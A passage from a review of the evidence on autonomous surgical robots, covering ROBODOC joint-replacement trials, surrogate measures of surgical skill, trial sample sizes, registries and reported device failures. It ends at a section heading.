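The lower number of fractures is the most convincing advantage here, because a broken thigh bone is itself a harm to the patient rather than a proxy for harm. But few fractures occurred overall. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* reports that three ROBODOC studies recorded fractures during manual surgery, and that the difference was statistically significant only in the two-centre Japanese trial, where all five fractures were in women.

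The robot could damage bone too. Dungy and Netravali also describe a series of 97 operations between 1997 and 2002, with nine technical complications. Five were pauses triggered by the motion sensor, which was working as intended. In two other cases, the thigh bone cracked and needed wiring. The milling tool damaged the rim of the socket in one case and, in another, cut into the greater trochanter, a bony point where hip muscles attach.

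The route surgeons took to the joint may explain part of the difference between Honl and colleagues' result and the Japanese ones. Both Japanese teams used a posterolateral approach, from behind and to the side, according to *Clinical, functional, and radiological outcomes of robotic assisted versus conventional total hip arthroplasty*, a review of randomised trials. This approach largely spares the gluteus medius. If that is the explanation, the surgeons' choice of incision mattered more to patients than the accuracy of the robot's milling.

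The pooled trials don't show clearly whether robots lead to more revisions. *Comparison of Surgical Time, Short-term Adverse Events, and Implant Placement Accuracy* combines five randomised trials of hip robots, with 541 patients, and finds 13 revisions after robotic surgery and 8 after manual surgery. This difference could be due to chance. Five of the 13 revisions were for dislocation and three for a severe limp. These eight are very probably the ones Honl and colleagues reported. If so, most of the excess comes from one trial.

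Nakamura, Sugano and colleagues (2018) noted in *Does Robotic Milling For Stem Implantation in Cementless THA Result in Improved Outcomes Scores*, a ten-year follow-up of a randomised trial, that few reports had compared robotic and manual stem insertion in hip replacement over the long term.

### Knees after ten years

The robot does more in a knee replacement, where it makes all the cuts in the thigh bone and shin bone while the surgeon holds a button that can stop it. The surgeon then balances the ligaments, tries out the implant parts, cements them in place and closes the wound. Surgeons have usually aimed for a leg within 3 degrees of straight, because earlier studies linked that alignment to longer-lasting implants.

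At Singapore General Hospital, Liow and colleagues found that no knees were more than 3 degrees out of alignment after robotic surgery, compared with 19.4% after manual surgery. At two years, patients who had robotic surgery did better on some measures of general health and vitality, but their knees did not function significantly better.

The hospital abandoned the robotic procedure in 10% of its patients, and Liow and colleagues cite a rate of 22% at another hospital. A common reason was a "workspace error", in which the robot calculated that the knee was outside its reach. Abandoning the robot could itself do harm. In one patient, the surgeon finished by hand and the shin component was too far to one side, so the patient needed another operation 20 months later. Liow and colleagues report a 3.2% rate of early revisions of this kind, which is probably one person, since their percentages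 fit a group of about 31 patients.

The largest randomised trial is Kim, Yoon and Park's *Does Robotic-assisted TKA Result in Better Outcome Scores or Long-Term Survivorship* (2020). One surgeon performed knee replacements on 1,406 patients in Seoul between 2002 and 2008, and the team followed 96% of them for an average of 13 years. The abstract doesn't name the robot, but a review, *Computer and robotic – assisted total knee arthroplasty*, identifies it as ROBODOC. In both the robotic and conventional groups, 2% of implants worked loose without infection, and 98% were still sound at 15 years. Complications were equally common. Kim, Yoon and Park could not recommend widespread use of the robot, given the extra time and expense.

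There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, some of the published statistics are inconsistent. Patients averaged 83 points for knee function after robotic surgery and 85 after manual surgery, with standard deviations of 7 and 6. In groups this large, that gap would be statistically significant, yet the abstract gives a p-value of 0.992. The gap favours manual surgery but is too small to matter much to a patient. Kim, Yoon and Park's *Erratum* (2021) corrected other figures. Second, the trial barely tested whether better alignment helps. The *Erratum* clarified that the robot had made a small difference to alignment within 3 degrees of neutral and none to larger errors.

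The other reason is that loosening is rare. If the robot had halved the rate from 2% to 1%, a trial with 724 knees in each group would fail to detect the improvement about two times in three.

Other long studies had similar results, however. *Survivorship in robotic total knee arthroplasty compared with conventional total knee arthroplasty* pools five comparisons lasting ten years or more, all with robots that cut by themselves. It finds 97.8% of robotic implants still in place, against 96.9% of manual ones, not a significant difference. The robotic groups had 6 revisions for loosening without infection and the manual groups had 15, which hints at a benefit, but only much larger trials could confirm it. *No Difference in Clinical Outcomes and Survivorship for Robotic, Navigational, and Conventional* (2022) followed 855 knees for at least ten years and found no difference in clinical outcomes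 or implant survival among the three methods.

### Why accuracy helped so little

About 97% of manually placed knee implants last ten years, so better placement can prevent only a few failures. A robot that adds time, equipment and abandoned procedures can easily cancel that benefit.

The robot may also have followed the wrong plan. A robot of this kind can be no better than its plan, and surgeons do not fully know what the best plan is. In the *Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty*, delegates agreed by 93% to 7% that robots do not significantly reduce hip dislocation, even though they may place the implant parts more precisely. The paper's reasons are that dislocation has many causes and that nobody has defined the safe range of positions for an individual patient.

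Some recent evidence is more favourable. *Robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty*, another review, gives most weight to a study of more than 16,000 matched patients, in which 0.09% of robotic patients and 0.39% of manual patients returned to hospital with a dislocation. Matching patients on recorded characteristics is weaker than randomising them, because the surgeons and hospitals that use robots may differ from others in unrecorded ways. "Robotic" hip surgery also includes systems in which the surgeon moves the tool and the robot only keeps it inside a boundary, so even if the robots did prevent those dislocations, autonomy might not be the reason.

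### How the bone-milling robots changed

Later versions of ROBODOC were more convenient and helped with more of the operation. An early version used pins in the bone to locate it, but now the surgeon touches points on the bone's exposed surface instead. ROBODOC at first prepared only the thigh bone in hip surgery, while a later version, the TSolution One, also guides work on the socket.

Between 2017 and 2018, surgeons at six US centres used the TSolution One to replace knees in 115 patients, in a study that Think Surgical funded to win FDA clearance. None of the patients had any of the seven serious injuries the investigators had listed in advance, such as damage to a major ligament or blood vessel, although a metal pin remained in one knee. About 11% of the knees ended up more than 3 degrees from the plan, which the investigators compared with 32% in older publications on manual surgery.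 The study had no control group, so it is better evidence of the robot's safety over one year than of whether it outperforms a surgeon.

In 2017, surgeons worried mostly about the robot's limited perception and flexibility. Liow and colleagues asked for a robot that could detect soft tissue, help balance the ligaments, and let the surgeon change the plan during the operation. All of these would require the robot to respond to the patient during surgery, whereas the existing one follows a scan made beforehand.

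Think Surgical's next knee robot, the TMINI, is a handheld device that was cleared in 2023 and compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand to keep to the plan. Lee and colleagues place it one level of autonomy below the TSolution One. In *A novel handheld wireless robot for total knee arthroplasty*, Sah, Womack and colleagues report no adverse events and no badly aligned knees in a small group of patients followed for three months. All five authors worked for the company or received payment from it. A manufacturer can evidently see advantages in less autonomy, and one may be that the patient's leg no longer has to stay locked to a large machine.

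### Waterjets and lasers

Robots cut soft tissue on their own as well as bone. The AquaBeam removes tissue from an enlarged prostate. The surgeon examines the gland with ultrasound and a camera inserted through the urethra, and completes a map of what to remove. The robot then removes that tissue with a heat-free jet of water. The FDA cleared the AquaBeam in 2017 as a new kind of device.

The AquaBeam shows that a surgeon can hand over the cutting of soft tissue as well as bone. But the surgeon first marks which tissue to remove, and the robot only has to direct its jet accurately within that boundary. It does not have to recognise a nerve or a vessel, or decide what to do if one turns up in an unexpected place.

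In laser eye surgery, the laser similarly cuts to settings the surgeon has chosen. Gumbs and colleagues add stereotactic radiosurgery, in which a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain while the clinician supervises. They argue from such examples that medicine has already accepted autonomy in devices "without ever naming it as such".

Gumbs and colleagues are right that patients and doctors accept machines that alter tissue without a person guiding the tool. But they acknowledge that this autonomy is programmed, not learned, so the precedent is narrower than it sounds. Doctors' acceptance of machines that carry out a preset plan gives little reason to think they would, or should, accept one that decides part of the plan during the operation.

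### What a fixed plan needs

These machines succeed partly because people set up the operation so that the target stays in its planned position or the system detects when it moves. Surgeons fix the thigh bone to the robot and dock the eye to the laser. If the bone shifts, the TSolution One's sensor stops the milling, and because bone is rigid, a few touches of the probe are enough to locate it again.

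The surgeon can also see the whole target before the robot starts, using a CT scan for bone or ultrasound for the prostate. This lets the surgeon check the entire plan in advance, which makes it reasonable to let the robot carry it out.

The task is also short, and the machine can usually stop partway through. If the TSolution One pauses while milling a thigh bone, the surgeon can register the bone again or finish by hand. Finishing by hand can go wrong, as the failed cases in Singapore show, but the surgeon seldom has to act within seconds.

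Few of these conditions hold in an operation such as a cholecystectomy. The gallbladder moves as the patient breathes and changes shape when an instrument pulls on it, so a scan soon stops matching the anatomy. Because fat and scar tissue can hide the duct and artery until someone dissects them free, the surgeon cannot approve a complete plan beforehand. If the instrument cuts an artery, the bleeding continues even after the robot stops.

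The record in bone therefore supports limited trust in robots that carry out a surgeon's plan on a target that has been scanned and held still. It provides hardly any evidence about robots that must find their target as they go. Honl and colleagues' trial is probably the most relevant part of that record for soft-tissue surgery, because the robot cut the planned tissue well but patients were harmed by damage to the tissue around it.

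## What would show that a robot operates better than a surgeon?

In Honl and colleagues' hip trial, ROBODOC fitted implants better than surgeons did, but more of its patients had dislocations, so whether it outperformed the surgeons depends on which result is used to judge it. A claim that a soft-tissue robot outperforms surgeons will mean little until its makers say what the robot does better, which surgeons they compared it with, which patients it operated on and how they counted its failures.

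Most of what researchers know about measuring soft-tissue surgery comes from human surgeons, some of them using teleoperated robots.

### Speed, smoothness and stitch spacing

Tests of autonomous robots usually measure how the operation was performed rather than how the patient fared. The STAR team measured stitch spacing, for example, and the SRT-H team measured smoothness of movement. Such surrogate measures are popular because researchers can measure stitch spacing in every bowel join, while only a few joins leak.

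In *Robotic-assisted versus laparoscopic bowel anastomoses* (Haney, Kowalewski and colleagues, 2023), 40 surgeons joined bowel in live pigs both by laparoscopy and with a teleoperated robot, in random order. A rater scored the videos without knowing how experienced each surgeon was, and the scores showed no overall difference between the two methods. Counting leaks instead would have allowed only one join per pig, so the trial would have needed an "immense number of pigs".

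A surrogate measure is useful if improving it also improves patients' outcomes. Bowel joined with evenly spaced stitches can still leak because the joined ends have a poor blood supply or pull against each other. Speed matters to a patient who is losing blood, but many operations could run 20 minutes longer without harm. Smooth movement may not affect the patient at all, and could just be a habit of surgeons who are good for other reasons.

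*Fundamental kinematic indicators predict surgical expertise and clinical outcomes in robot-assisted surgery* (Ueki, Hara et al., 2026) tracked the instruments in 98 teleoperated prostate removals while the surgeon sewed the bladder to the urethra. Proctors, surgeons certified to supervise others, moved the instruments about 44% more smoothly than the other surgeons and finished the join in 46 minutes rather than 68. Their patients did not have clearly better outcomes. The join leaked in 4 of the proctors' 68 patients and 1 of the other surgeons' 30, and blood loss was similar. At three months, 46% of the proctors' patients had regained continence, compared with 23% of the others, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. By six months, the gap had narrowed to 59% against 53%.

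The study shows that a measure can be very good at identifying experts while its effect on patients remains unknown. There were only five leaks, so the study could have missed a real difference and doesn't prove that smoothness is irrelevant. The smoothness score also depended heavily on how long the task took, so it was partly a measure of speed.

Records of movement can predict patient outcomes if they include what the instrument was doing and to which tissue. Heard, Deo and colleagues (*AI model predicts patient outcomes from surgical gestures*, 2026) labelled every gesture, such as a cut or a push, during the part of 147 prostate removals when the surgeon frees the nerves needed for erections. They trained a neural network to predict which men would have intact erectile function a year later. Given one man who recovered and one who did not, a network using only the sequence of gestures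 would correctly identify the man who recovered about 78% of the time. Adding the location and purpose of each gesture raised this to 85%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

Heard and colleagues say they are far from showing that the gestures cause the recovery. An earlier study of 80 operations, *Surgical gestures as a method to quantify surgical performance*, found that similar choices of gesture led to different recovery rates depending on the surgeon's experience. A robot trained to imitate the gestures from successful operations might therefore not achieve the same recovery rates.

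A surrogate measure sometimes favours the worse surgeon. In *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, Wang, Wilder and colleagues (2024) compared peer ratings of ten kidney surgeons' skill with the results of those surgeons' patients. For each extra point of skill on a five-point scale, the rate of tumour left at the edge of the cut was about 8 percentage points lower, and the readmission rate was about 6 percentage points lower. But the more skilled surgeons were also more likely to clamp the kidney's blood supply for over 30 minutes, which can damage the kidney, so ranking the ten by clamp time would have tended to put the better surgeons below the worse ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the more skilled surgeons received harder cases.

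### When ratings of skill predict complications

The best-known evidence that experts can recognise safe surgery on video comes from *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013). Twenty surgeons in Michigan each submitted one video of a laparoscopic gastric bypass, an operation for obesity. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know whose work they were watching, rated each video from 1 to 5, and the average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. Birkmeyer and colleagues then compared the ratings with outcomes for 10,343 patients in an audited registry.

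| Result | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Deaths | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Reoperations | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmissions | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

The faster surgeons were also the safer ones, probably because skilled surgeons waste fewer movements and not because hurrying helps.

The study involved only 20 surgeons, who picked their own videos, and it could not prove that technique caused the differences. *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), a letter to the journal, objected that gastric bypass is fairly standard and that the finding might not hold for other kinds of surgery.

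Later work partly answers this objection. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* (Grüter, Van Lieshout and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 55 studies of video ratings. Only 12 compared the ratings with patient outcomes, but 11 of those found that better-rated surgery was associated with better results, in bowel and stomach operations as well as obesity surgery. Most of the other studies checked the ratings against the surgeon's experience, expert opinion or a different rating scale, which doesn't show whether the ratings are related to patient outcomes.

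The 12 studies also contain exceptions. In one, patients had more leaks after a stomach-reducing operation if their surgeon scored higher on some of its steps. In another, ratings had no connection with weight loss, recovery from related illnesses or patient satisfaction. Ratings of technique seem to predict early complications better than lasting benefit. However, *Surgical Technical Skill and Long-Term Survival After Surgery for Colon Cancer* (Stenger, 2020) reports that patients with colon cancer lived longer if their surgeon had a higher rating.

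All of these correlations come from people and may not hold for robots. A surgeon who moves smoothly has usually done the operation many times and learned to recognise unusual anatomy and to stop when something looks wrong. Engineers can make a robot move smoothly without giving it those skills. A robot's high score on a scale that works for surgeons is therefore weak evidence until somebody shows that the scale predicts outcomes for robots too. The measures most likely to carry over are those closest to the harm, such as tumour left behind or a clip that slips off, because they matter to the patient whether a surgeon or a robot operates.

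### Better than which surgeon?

Suppose a robot performed gastric bypasses with a complication rate of 10%. That would be lower than the rate for the lowest-rated surgeons in Michigan but about twice the rate for the highest-rated. The robot's makers could truthfully say that it outperformed surgeons, but a patient of one of the best surgeons would be making a mistake by choosing it.

Which surgeons a robot should be compared with depends on the decision. A health service deciding whether robots would improve results across a country should compare them with the average surgeon, assuming they would replace surgeons of every standard. A patient who can choose a leading surgeon needs a comparison with leading surgeons. Most patients can't choose, so they need a comparison with the surgeon who would otherwise operate. In some places, the alternative is a surgeon who rarely does the procedure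 or no surgeon at all.

Researchers tend to recruit experienced surgeons at specialist centres, so the surgeon available to a patient is often less practised than the surgeons in trials. Practice is related to skill. *The Impact of Hospital Volume on Bariatric Surgery Safety* reports that surgeons with lower skill ratings did about 53 gastric bypasses a year, compared with about 157 for those with higher ratings. Among kidney surgeons studied by Wang and colleagues, each extra point of rated skill was associated with about 11 more operations a year. A robot that only equalled the surgeons in trials could therefore still be an improvement for patients at a small hospital. If the robot had only beaten a group of trainees, it might be no improvement for patients whose surgeon is not a trainee.

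In the pig trial by Haney and colleagues, even a teleoperated robot's benefit depended on who used it. Surgeons with little laparoscopic experience scored about four points higher with the robot than without it, but the full group of 40 did not score significantly higher.

Whether a robot outperforms surgeons also depends on the equipment the surgeons use. Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, analysed records of 737,908 gallbladder removals paid for by Medicare, the US insurance programme that mainly covers older people. In the subset used for their main comparison, 0.72% of patients needed surgery to repair an injured bile duct after a teleoperated operation, against 0.23% after ordinary laparoscopy. An autonomous robot with a rate of 0.5% would do better than surgeons using teleoperated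 robots, but would have more than twice the rate of surgeons using hand-held instruments. A company might naturally compare its robot only with teleoperated surgery if both used the same machine, and could then report a real improvement even if its robot did worse than ordinary laparoscopy.

Surgeons also improve while engineers are building robots. *Validation of the new "Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification" system* reports an analysis of 307,788 gallbladder operations in which the rate of bile duct injuries fell from 0.69% in 1994–1999 to 0.22% in 2010–2014. A robot with an injury rate of 0.5% would have outperformed the surgeons of the late 1990s but not those of the early 2010s. Researchers who compare a new robot with old published rates, as the investigators did in the TSolution One knee study, risk overstating how well it performs against current surgeons.

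Under supervised autonomy, the comparison is between a robot and surgeon working together and a surgeon working alone. If the pair did better, that would be a reason to use them together, but it would not justify removing the surgeon.

### How many operations it would take

SRT-H succeeded in all eight of its operations, but eight operations are too few to show that its failure rate is low. A robot that fails in a proportion *p* of its operations has a (1 − *p*)^8 chance of succeeding eight times in a row. This chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31%, so the record rules out only failure rates above about 31% at 95% confidence.

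Counting tasks instead of operations makes the record look longer but adds no information. The robot completed all 136 tasks (17 in each of eight operations), which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 2.2% per task. But a robot that failed at 2.2% of its tasks and could not recover would fail in 31% of its operations, the same limit we get from counting operations. Even a robot that succeeded at 99% of its tasks would, without recovery, complete all 17 in only 84% of operations.

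Comparing rates of serious injury takes far more operations than comparing rates of failure, because serious injuries are much rarer. In cholecystectomy, the rate of bile duct injury depends on which injuries are counted and who has the operation. The review *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* puts major injuries at 0.1% of planned operations and 0.3% of emergencies. Including minor injuries raises the figures to 0.4% and 0.8%. *Bile Duct Injury During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Bidarmaghz, Sabat and colleagues, 2024) cites a range of 0.08% to 0.3% from large studies.

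If surgeons cause a serious injury in, for example, 0.3% of operations, a robot performing 17 tasks per operation could cause one no more than about once in 5,700 tasks to match them. Showing with 95% confidence that the robot's rate was below 0.3% would take about 1,000 consecutive operations without a serious injury, because a robot with a 0.3% rate would have only about a 5% chance of achieving that (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). If one injury occurred, it would take about 1,600 operations. Even a robot with a true rate of 0.15%, half the surgeons' rate, would have only a 22% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an injury.

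Passing would still not amount to a comparison, because the surgeons' 0.3% comes from different patients. The standard remedy is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the robot. In a superiority trial, researchers look for a difference too large to put down to luck. The number of patients they need in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

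where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two injury rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall from 0.3% to 0.15%, the formula gives about 15,700 patients per group. At those rates, the trial would expect about 47 injuries in the surgeons' group and 24 in the robot's, and its conclusion would rest on those 71 or so patients out of more than 31,000.

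A non-inferiority trial aims only to show that the robot is not worse than the surgeon by more than an acceptable amount, called the margin, which researchers set in advance. Finding "no significant difference" does not show this, because a trial that is too small can miss a real difference. Ueki and colleagues found no significant difference between leak rates of 5.9% and 3.3%, but this does not show that the rates are equal.

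Non-inferiority trials are often smaller than superiority trials, but only when the margin is wide. In the table, both kinds of trial are held to the same standards of error and power, and the robot and the surgeons are assumed to be equally safe in the non-inferiority trials.

| Aim of the trial | Injury or complication rates | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a halving of common complications | 26% against 13% | about 140 |
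| Detect the bile duct gap that Mullens and colleagues found | 0.72% against 0.23% | about 3,100 |
| Rule out a doubling of a rare injury | 0.3% for both, margin up to 0.6% | about 5,200 |
| Detect a halving of a rare injury | 0.3% against 0.15% | about 15,700 |
| Rule out a rise of half in a rare injury | 0.3% for both, margin up to 0.45% | about 20,900 |

A trial of a few hundred patients could show that a robot reduced common complications and still miss a large rise in a rare, devastating one. A non-inferiority result could justify using a robot that was cheaper or easier to obtain than a surgeon, but it would not show that the robot operated better.

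These figures are also optimistic because they are calculated as if every operation were independent. Patients of the same surgeon tend to have similar results, so a trial with few surgeons provides less information than the same number of independent operations would. Every copy of a robot may run the same software, so one weakness could affect patients in every hospital that uses it.

### How a trial can favour the robot

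A robot can look safer than surgeons simply because it operates on easier patients. When Mullens and colleagues divided patients into three groups by risk, surgeons using ordinary laparoscopy injured the bile duct in 0.15% of the low-risk group and 0.33% of the high-risk group. A robot exactly as safe as those surgeons would appear more than twice as safe if it took the low-risk patients and surgeons took the high-risk ones. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a surgeon responsible for a new machine will naturally start with patients who have normal anatomy and little inflammation, just as the SRT-H team rejected organs with unusual anatomy when it collected training data.

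Case selection can also make a robot look worse than it is. In the same Medicare data, the overall complication rate was higher with the teleoperated robot (28.8% against 25.9%), but within each of the three risk groups it was slightly lower. This is probably because more of the robot's patients were high-risk. Bile duct injuries, however, were still about three times as common with the robot in every risk group, and low-risk patients who had robotic surgery suffered more of them than high-risk patients who had laparoscopy. Only randomisation would also have balanced, on average, the unrecorded differences between patients.

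Even a randomised trial can mislead if researchers leave out operations that a human had to finish, as Honl and colleagues did when they counted dislocations. For example, a robot might begin 1,000 operations and hand the 100 hardest to a surgeon, with two injuries among the 900 it completes and four among the 100 it hands over. Counting only the operations the robot completed gives an injury rate of 0.22%, while counting all 1,000 gives 0.6%. The second figure is the fair one because a patient who agrees to robotic surgery cannot know in advance whether the robot will finish the operation. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts each patient in the group to which they were randomly assigned, even if a surgeon took over from the robot.

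Even an intention-to-treat analysis leaves out the injuries that a supervising surgeon prevented, so researchers need to report takeovers and the reasons for them alongside the patients' results.

Assessors may also be biased if they know which operations the robot performed. *Robotic intracorporeal anastomosis enhances technical precision while reducing surgeon cognitive load* (Leang, Lourensz and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 teleoperated and 66 laparoscopic bowel joins during gastric bypass. It describes the two assessors as blinded, but they used one general skill scale for the robotic videos and another for the laparoscopic ones, so they must have known which was which. The overall scores were almost equal. The robot did better on two measures, misplaced needles and missed knots, but only among patients having their first such operation. The groups also differed in difficulty, since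 71% of the laparoscopic patients were having repeat surgery, compared with 51% of the robotic patients.

Leang and colleagues argue that complication rates and hospital stays may be too insensitive to detect real differences in precision. A small trial can easily miss a real benefit, but that is at least as good a reason to run a larger trial as to measure precision as a surrogate. If a gain in precision is too small to show up in patients' outcomes even in a large trial, it is hard to see why patients should value it. Death and reoperation also leave less room for an assessor's opinion. For outcomes that need judgement, such as pain or a mild leak, the trial can use an examiner who sees the patient but not the video.

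Inexperience can bias a comparison for or against the robot. Mullens and colleagues suggest that robotic cholecystectomy may have more bile duct injuries partly because surgeons use the operation for training while they qualify on the robot. If so, some of the harm would fade with practice. Experience with another technique doesn't necessarily help, since surgeons practised in laparoscopy did not perform significantly better on the robot than novices did in the pig trial. An autonomous robot would not need a manually skilled operator, but staff would still have to learn how to position it, choose its patients and take over from it. A trial that began on the first day would count their early mistakes against the robot, while one that compared a well-rehearsed robot team with surgeons new to the procedure would favour the robot.

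Researchers can reduce this problem by checking surgeons' skills before the trial starts. Grüter and colleagues note that two large trials of bowel surgery techniques, ROLARR and ALaCaRT, had no quality control of the surgery, which may have influenced their results. In the ROMIO trial of minimally invasive and open surgery on the oesophagus, assessors scored videos of the participating surgeons for qualities such as respect for tissue and technical safety, according to *Development and application of quality assurance methods for interventions*. A trial of an autonomous robot would need the same evidence about the human surgeons to show what standard of surgeon the robot had beaten.

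Surgical trials have less experience with a robot whose software can change overnight. Engineers will want to retrain a learned policy whenever it makes a mistake, and a trial that takes years gives them many chances. But Yee and colleagues found in their simulator that a small change in training can make a policy much more dangerous. If a robot completed 1,000 operations without an injury under four successive versions of its software, with 250 operations each, the latest version's record would rule out only injury rates above about 1.2%. The cleanest solution is to leave the software unchanged until the trial ends. Patients late in the trial would then get a robot with faults that its makers already know how to correct, which becomes hard to defend if a fault is dangerous. In that case the researchers should stop, correct the fault and restart the count of operations from zero.

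### Rare harms after approval

No company is likely to run a trial with 31,000 patients before it sells a robot. A more realistic plan is to measure common complications in a trial of several hundred or a few thousand patients and then, after approval, to track every patient who has the procedure in a database called a registry. IDEAL, a framework for evaluating new operations, also moves from small first studies to trials to long-term monitoring.

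Large databases can reveal differences in rare injuries. Mullens and colleagues used Medicare billing records from 2010 to 2021, which included about 25,000 robotic operations. That was enough to detect a difference in an injury that affects fewer than one patient in a hundred, even though readmissions and overall complications were similar. A larger US study of just over a million patients found nearly the same gap, 0.7% against 0.2%, according to *Post-cholecystectomy Bile Duct Injury in Mexico*, but the two US studies may share many patients.

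But this evidence came only after use of robotic cholecystectomy had grown 37-fold in a decade. If the robotic method, or surgeons' inexperience with it, caused the whole difference, about 120 patients in the Medicare records needed a bile duct repair that they would have avoided with laparoscopy. A registry protects future patients by recording harm to earlier ones, so it works best if somebody checks it continually and has agreed beforehand what injury rate would stop the programme.

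Case selection is also a problem in a registry, because doctors rather than chance decide who gets the robot. Billing records make this harder to correct, since they were designed for payment and leave out much of what happened in the operation. Clinical registries can include more of this detail. In the Michigan registry that Wang and colleagues used, trained staff at each hospital enter details from the medical record, including the size and position of the tumour, and auditors check the data periodically. For an autonomous robot, staff would also need to record the software version, the reason for choosing the robot, and every time a surgeon took over. Without the software version, an average across all versions could hide injuries caused by one update.

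## What goes wrong, and can a supervising surgeon catch it?

An autonomous surgical robot can misjudge the anatomy, choose the wrong action, move inaccurately or break down. The usual safeguard is a surgeon who watches and takes over when something goes wrong. How well this works depends on the failure. A surgeon can redo a loose stitch without hurrying, but has almost no time to stop scissors closing on the wrong duct.

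Robots with learned policies have hardly any record of soft-tissue surgery in patients, so reports of real failures come from related machines. These include teleoperated robots, robots that help surgeons cut bone, and navigation systems that show surgeons where their instruments are.

### Mistakes about the anatomy

The most feared error in gallbladder removal is mistaking the main bile duct for the gallbladder's own duct. A robot that did this could still place its clips perfectly and cut smoothly, and it would score very well on most surrogate measures. SRT-H's tests on pig organs provide little evidence about this danger, because people had probably exposed both tubes beforehand.

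The best-publicised allegations of an AI system misplacing anatomy concern sinus surgery, where the instruments pass close to the brain and the carotid arteries. The TruDi Navigation System shows the surgeon where the instruments are inside the patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent announced that it had added machine-learning software, which identifies anatomy and calculates a short path between two points the surgeon chooses. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, describes FDA reports of injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One patient leaked fluid from around the brain, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two had strokes after injury to a major artery.

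Both stroke patients have sued. A lawyer for one told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Acclarent denies the allegations, and its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence linking the system or its AI to any injury. Reuters could not independently verify the claims.

With TruDi, which is not a robot, the surgeon holds the instruments throughout. If the allegations are true, this makes them more troubling for supervised autonomy, because even a surgeon operating by hand would have missed the error when he was relying on the display that contained it. A supervisor with no other source of information will tend to share the machine's mistakes.

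Unfamiliar tissue makes such mistakes more likely. Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, point out that even routine operations involve natural variations in anatomy and changes from earlier surgery. A learned policy has been trained only on the variations in its data. In live rabbits, the Seoul team's network for recognising the phase of an operation matched the surgeon's judgement only about a quarter of the time.

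Programmed software can fail on unusual patients too. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall REAL INTELLIGENCE CORI Welcome Box USA* (2023) concerns a knee robot whose software left out a planning stage. The stage was meant to appear only when the knee was markedly deformed and the surgeon chose a particular reference line on the bone, so a hospital could have treated many ordinary knees without discovering the fault.

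A surgeon who is unsure of the anatomy can slow down, look from another angle or ask a colleague. A robot running a learned policy produces a movement from whatever image it receives, unless engineers have given it a way to estimate its own uncertainty. That estimate must also be calibrated, so that actions it rates at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Calibration on familiar cases doesn't guarantee calibration on unusual ones, so the robot can report high confidence in an unusual case when it should stop.

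Blood and smoke add to the problem by hiding the tissue. In a perspective article with no experiments, *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery*, Wang, Bai and Ren (2026) propose that a robot rely more on earlier scans when smoke or blood covers the view, and move more cautiously as its uncertainty grows. But a scan of soft tissue soon goes out of date, and it cannot show which vessel has started to bleed. SRT-H worked despite red dye, but a spurting artery is a much harder test. A surgeon watching through the robot's camera loses the view at the same moment as the robot.

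### Small errors and broken parts

A learned policy's small errors can compound, because each one changes the policy's next input. Suppose a task consists of 100 short movements, and each has a 0.1% chance of putting the instrument in a position that the training data never covered. If the policy recovers immediately, it will make 0.1 bad movements per task on average. If it can't recover, every later movement is unreliable too, and the average rises to about five. Without recovery, doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the number of bad movements. This is why demonstrations of recovery, such as those the SRT-H team recorded, are valuable.

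Robots that follow a plan are more prone to positioning errors. If the software matches the patient to the scan incorrectly, the whole plan shifts. Rowe and Rowe (2026), in *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*, reviewed 140 reports to the Australian regulator about systems used in joint replacement. With most of these systems, the surgeon cuts while the machine guides or restricts the tool.

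Nine of the 45 reports on the MAKO robot described cuts beyond the planned limits. In one, the cuts went 1.5 to 3 millimetres too deep even though the robot's boundary control was switched on. With another robot, the ROSA, a cut planned at 9.5 millimetres measured 13 millimetres afterwards, despite a check during the operation. Eight of the 15 reports on an older navigation system described a result that differed from the one on the display, and no error message appeared in any of the eight to alert the surgeon.

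Surgical robots also malfunction. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) analysed 10,624 reports about robotic surgery made to the FDA between 2000 and 2013. Nearly all of the surgery was teleoperated. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into the patient in 14.7% of the reports, electricity arced from an instrument in 10.5%, and instruments operated unintentionally in 8.6%. Surgical teams had to restart the system in 3.1% of the reported events and switch to another technique in 7.3%.

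An autonomous robot would have many of these faults too, and good software can't prevent all of them. MedTech Dive reports that Intuitive Surgical recalled a type of staple cartridge for its robots after reports of incomplete staple lines, four serious injuries and one death. A robot could position such a stapler perfectly and still leave a leak. A stop button doesn't solve every mechanical problem either. In one of the Australian reports, a MAKO's cutting burr came off its motor, kept spinning and damaged the thigh bone.

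### One defect in every hospital

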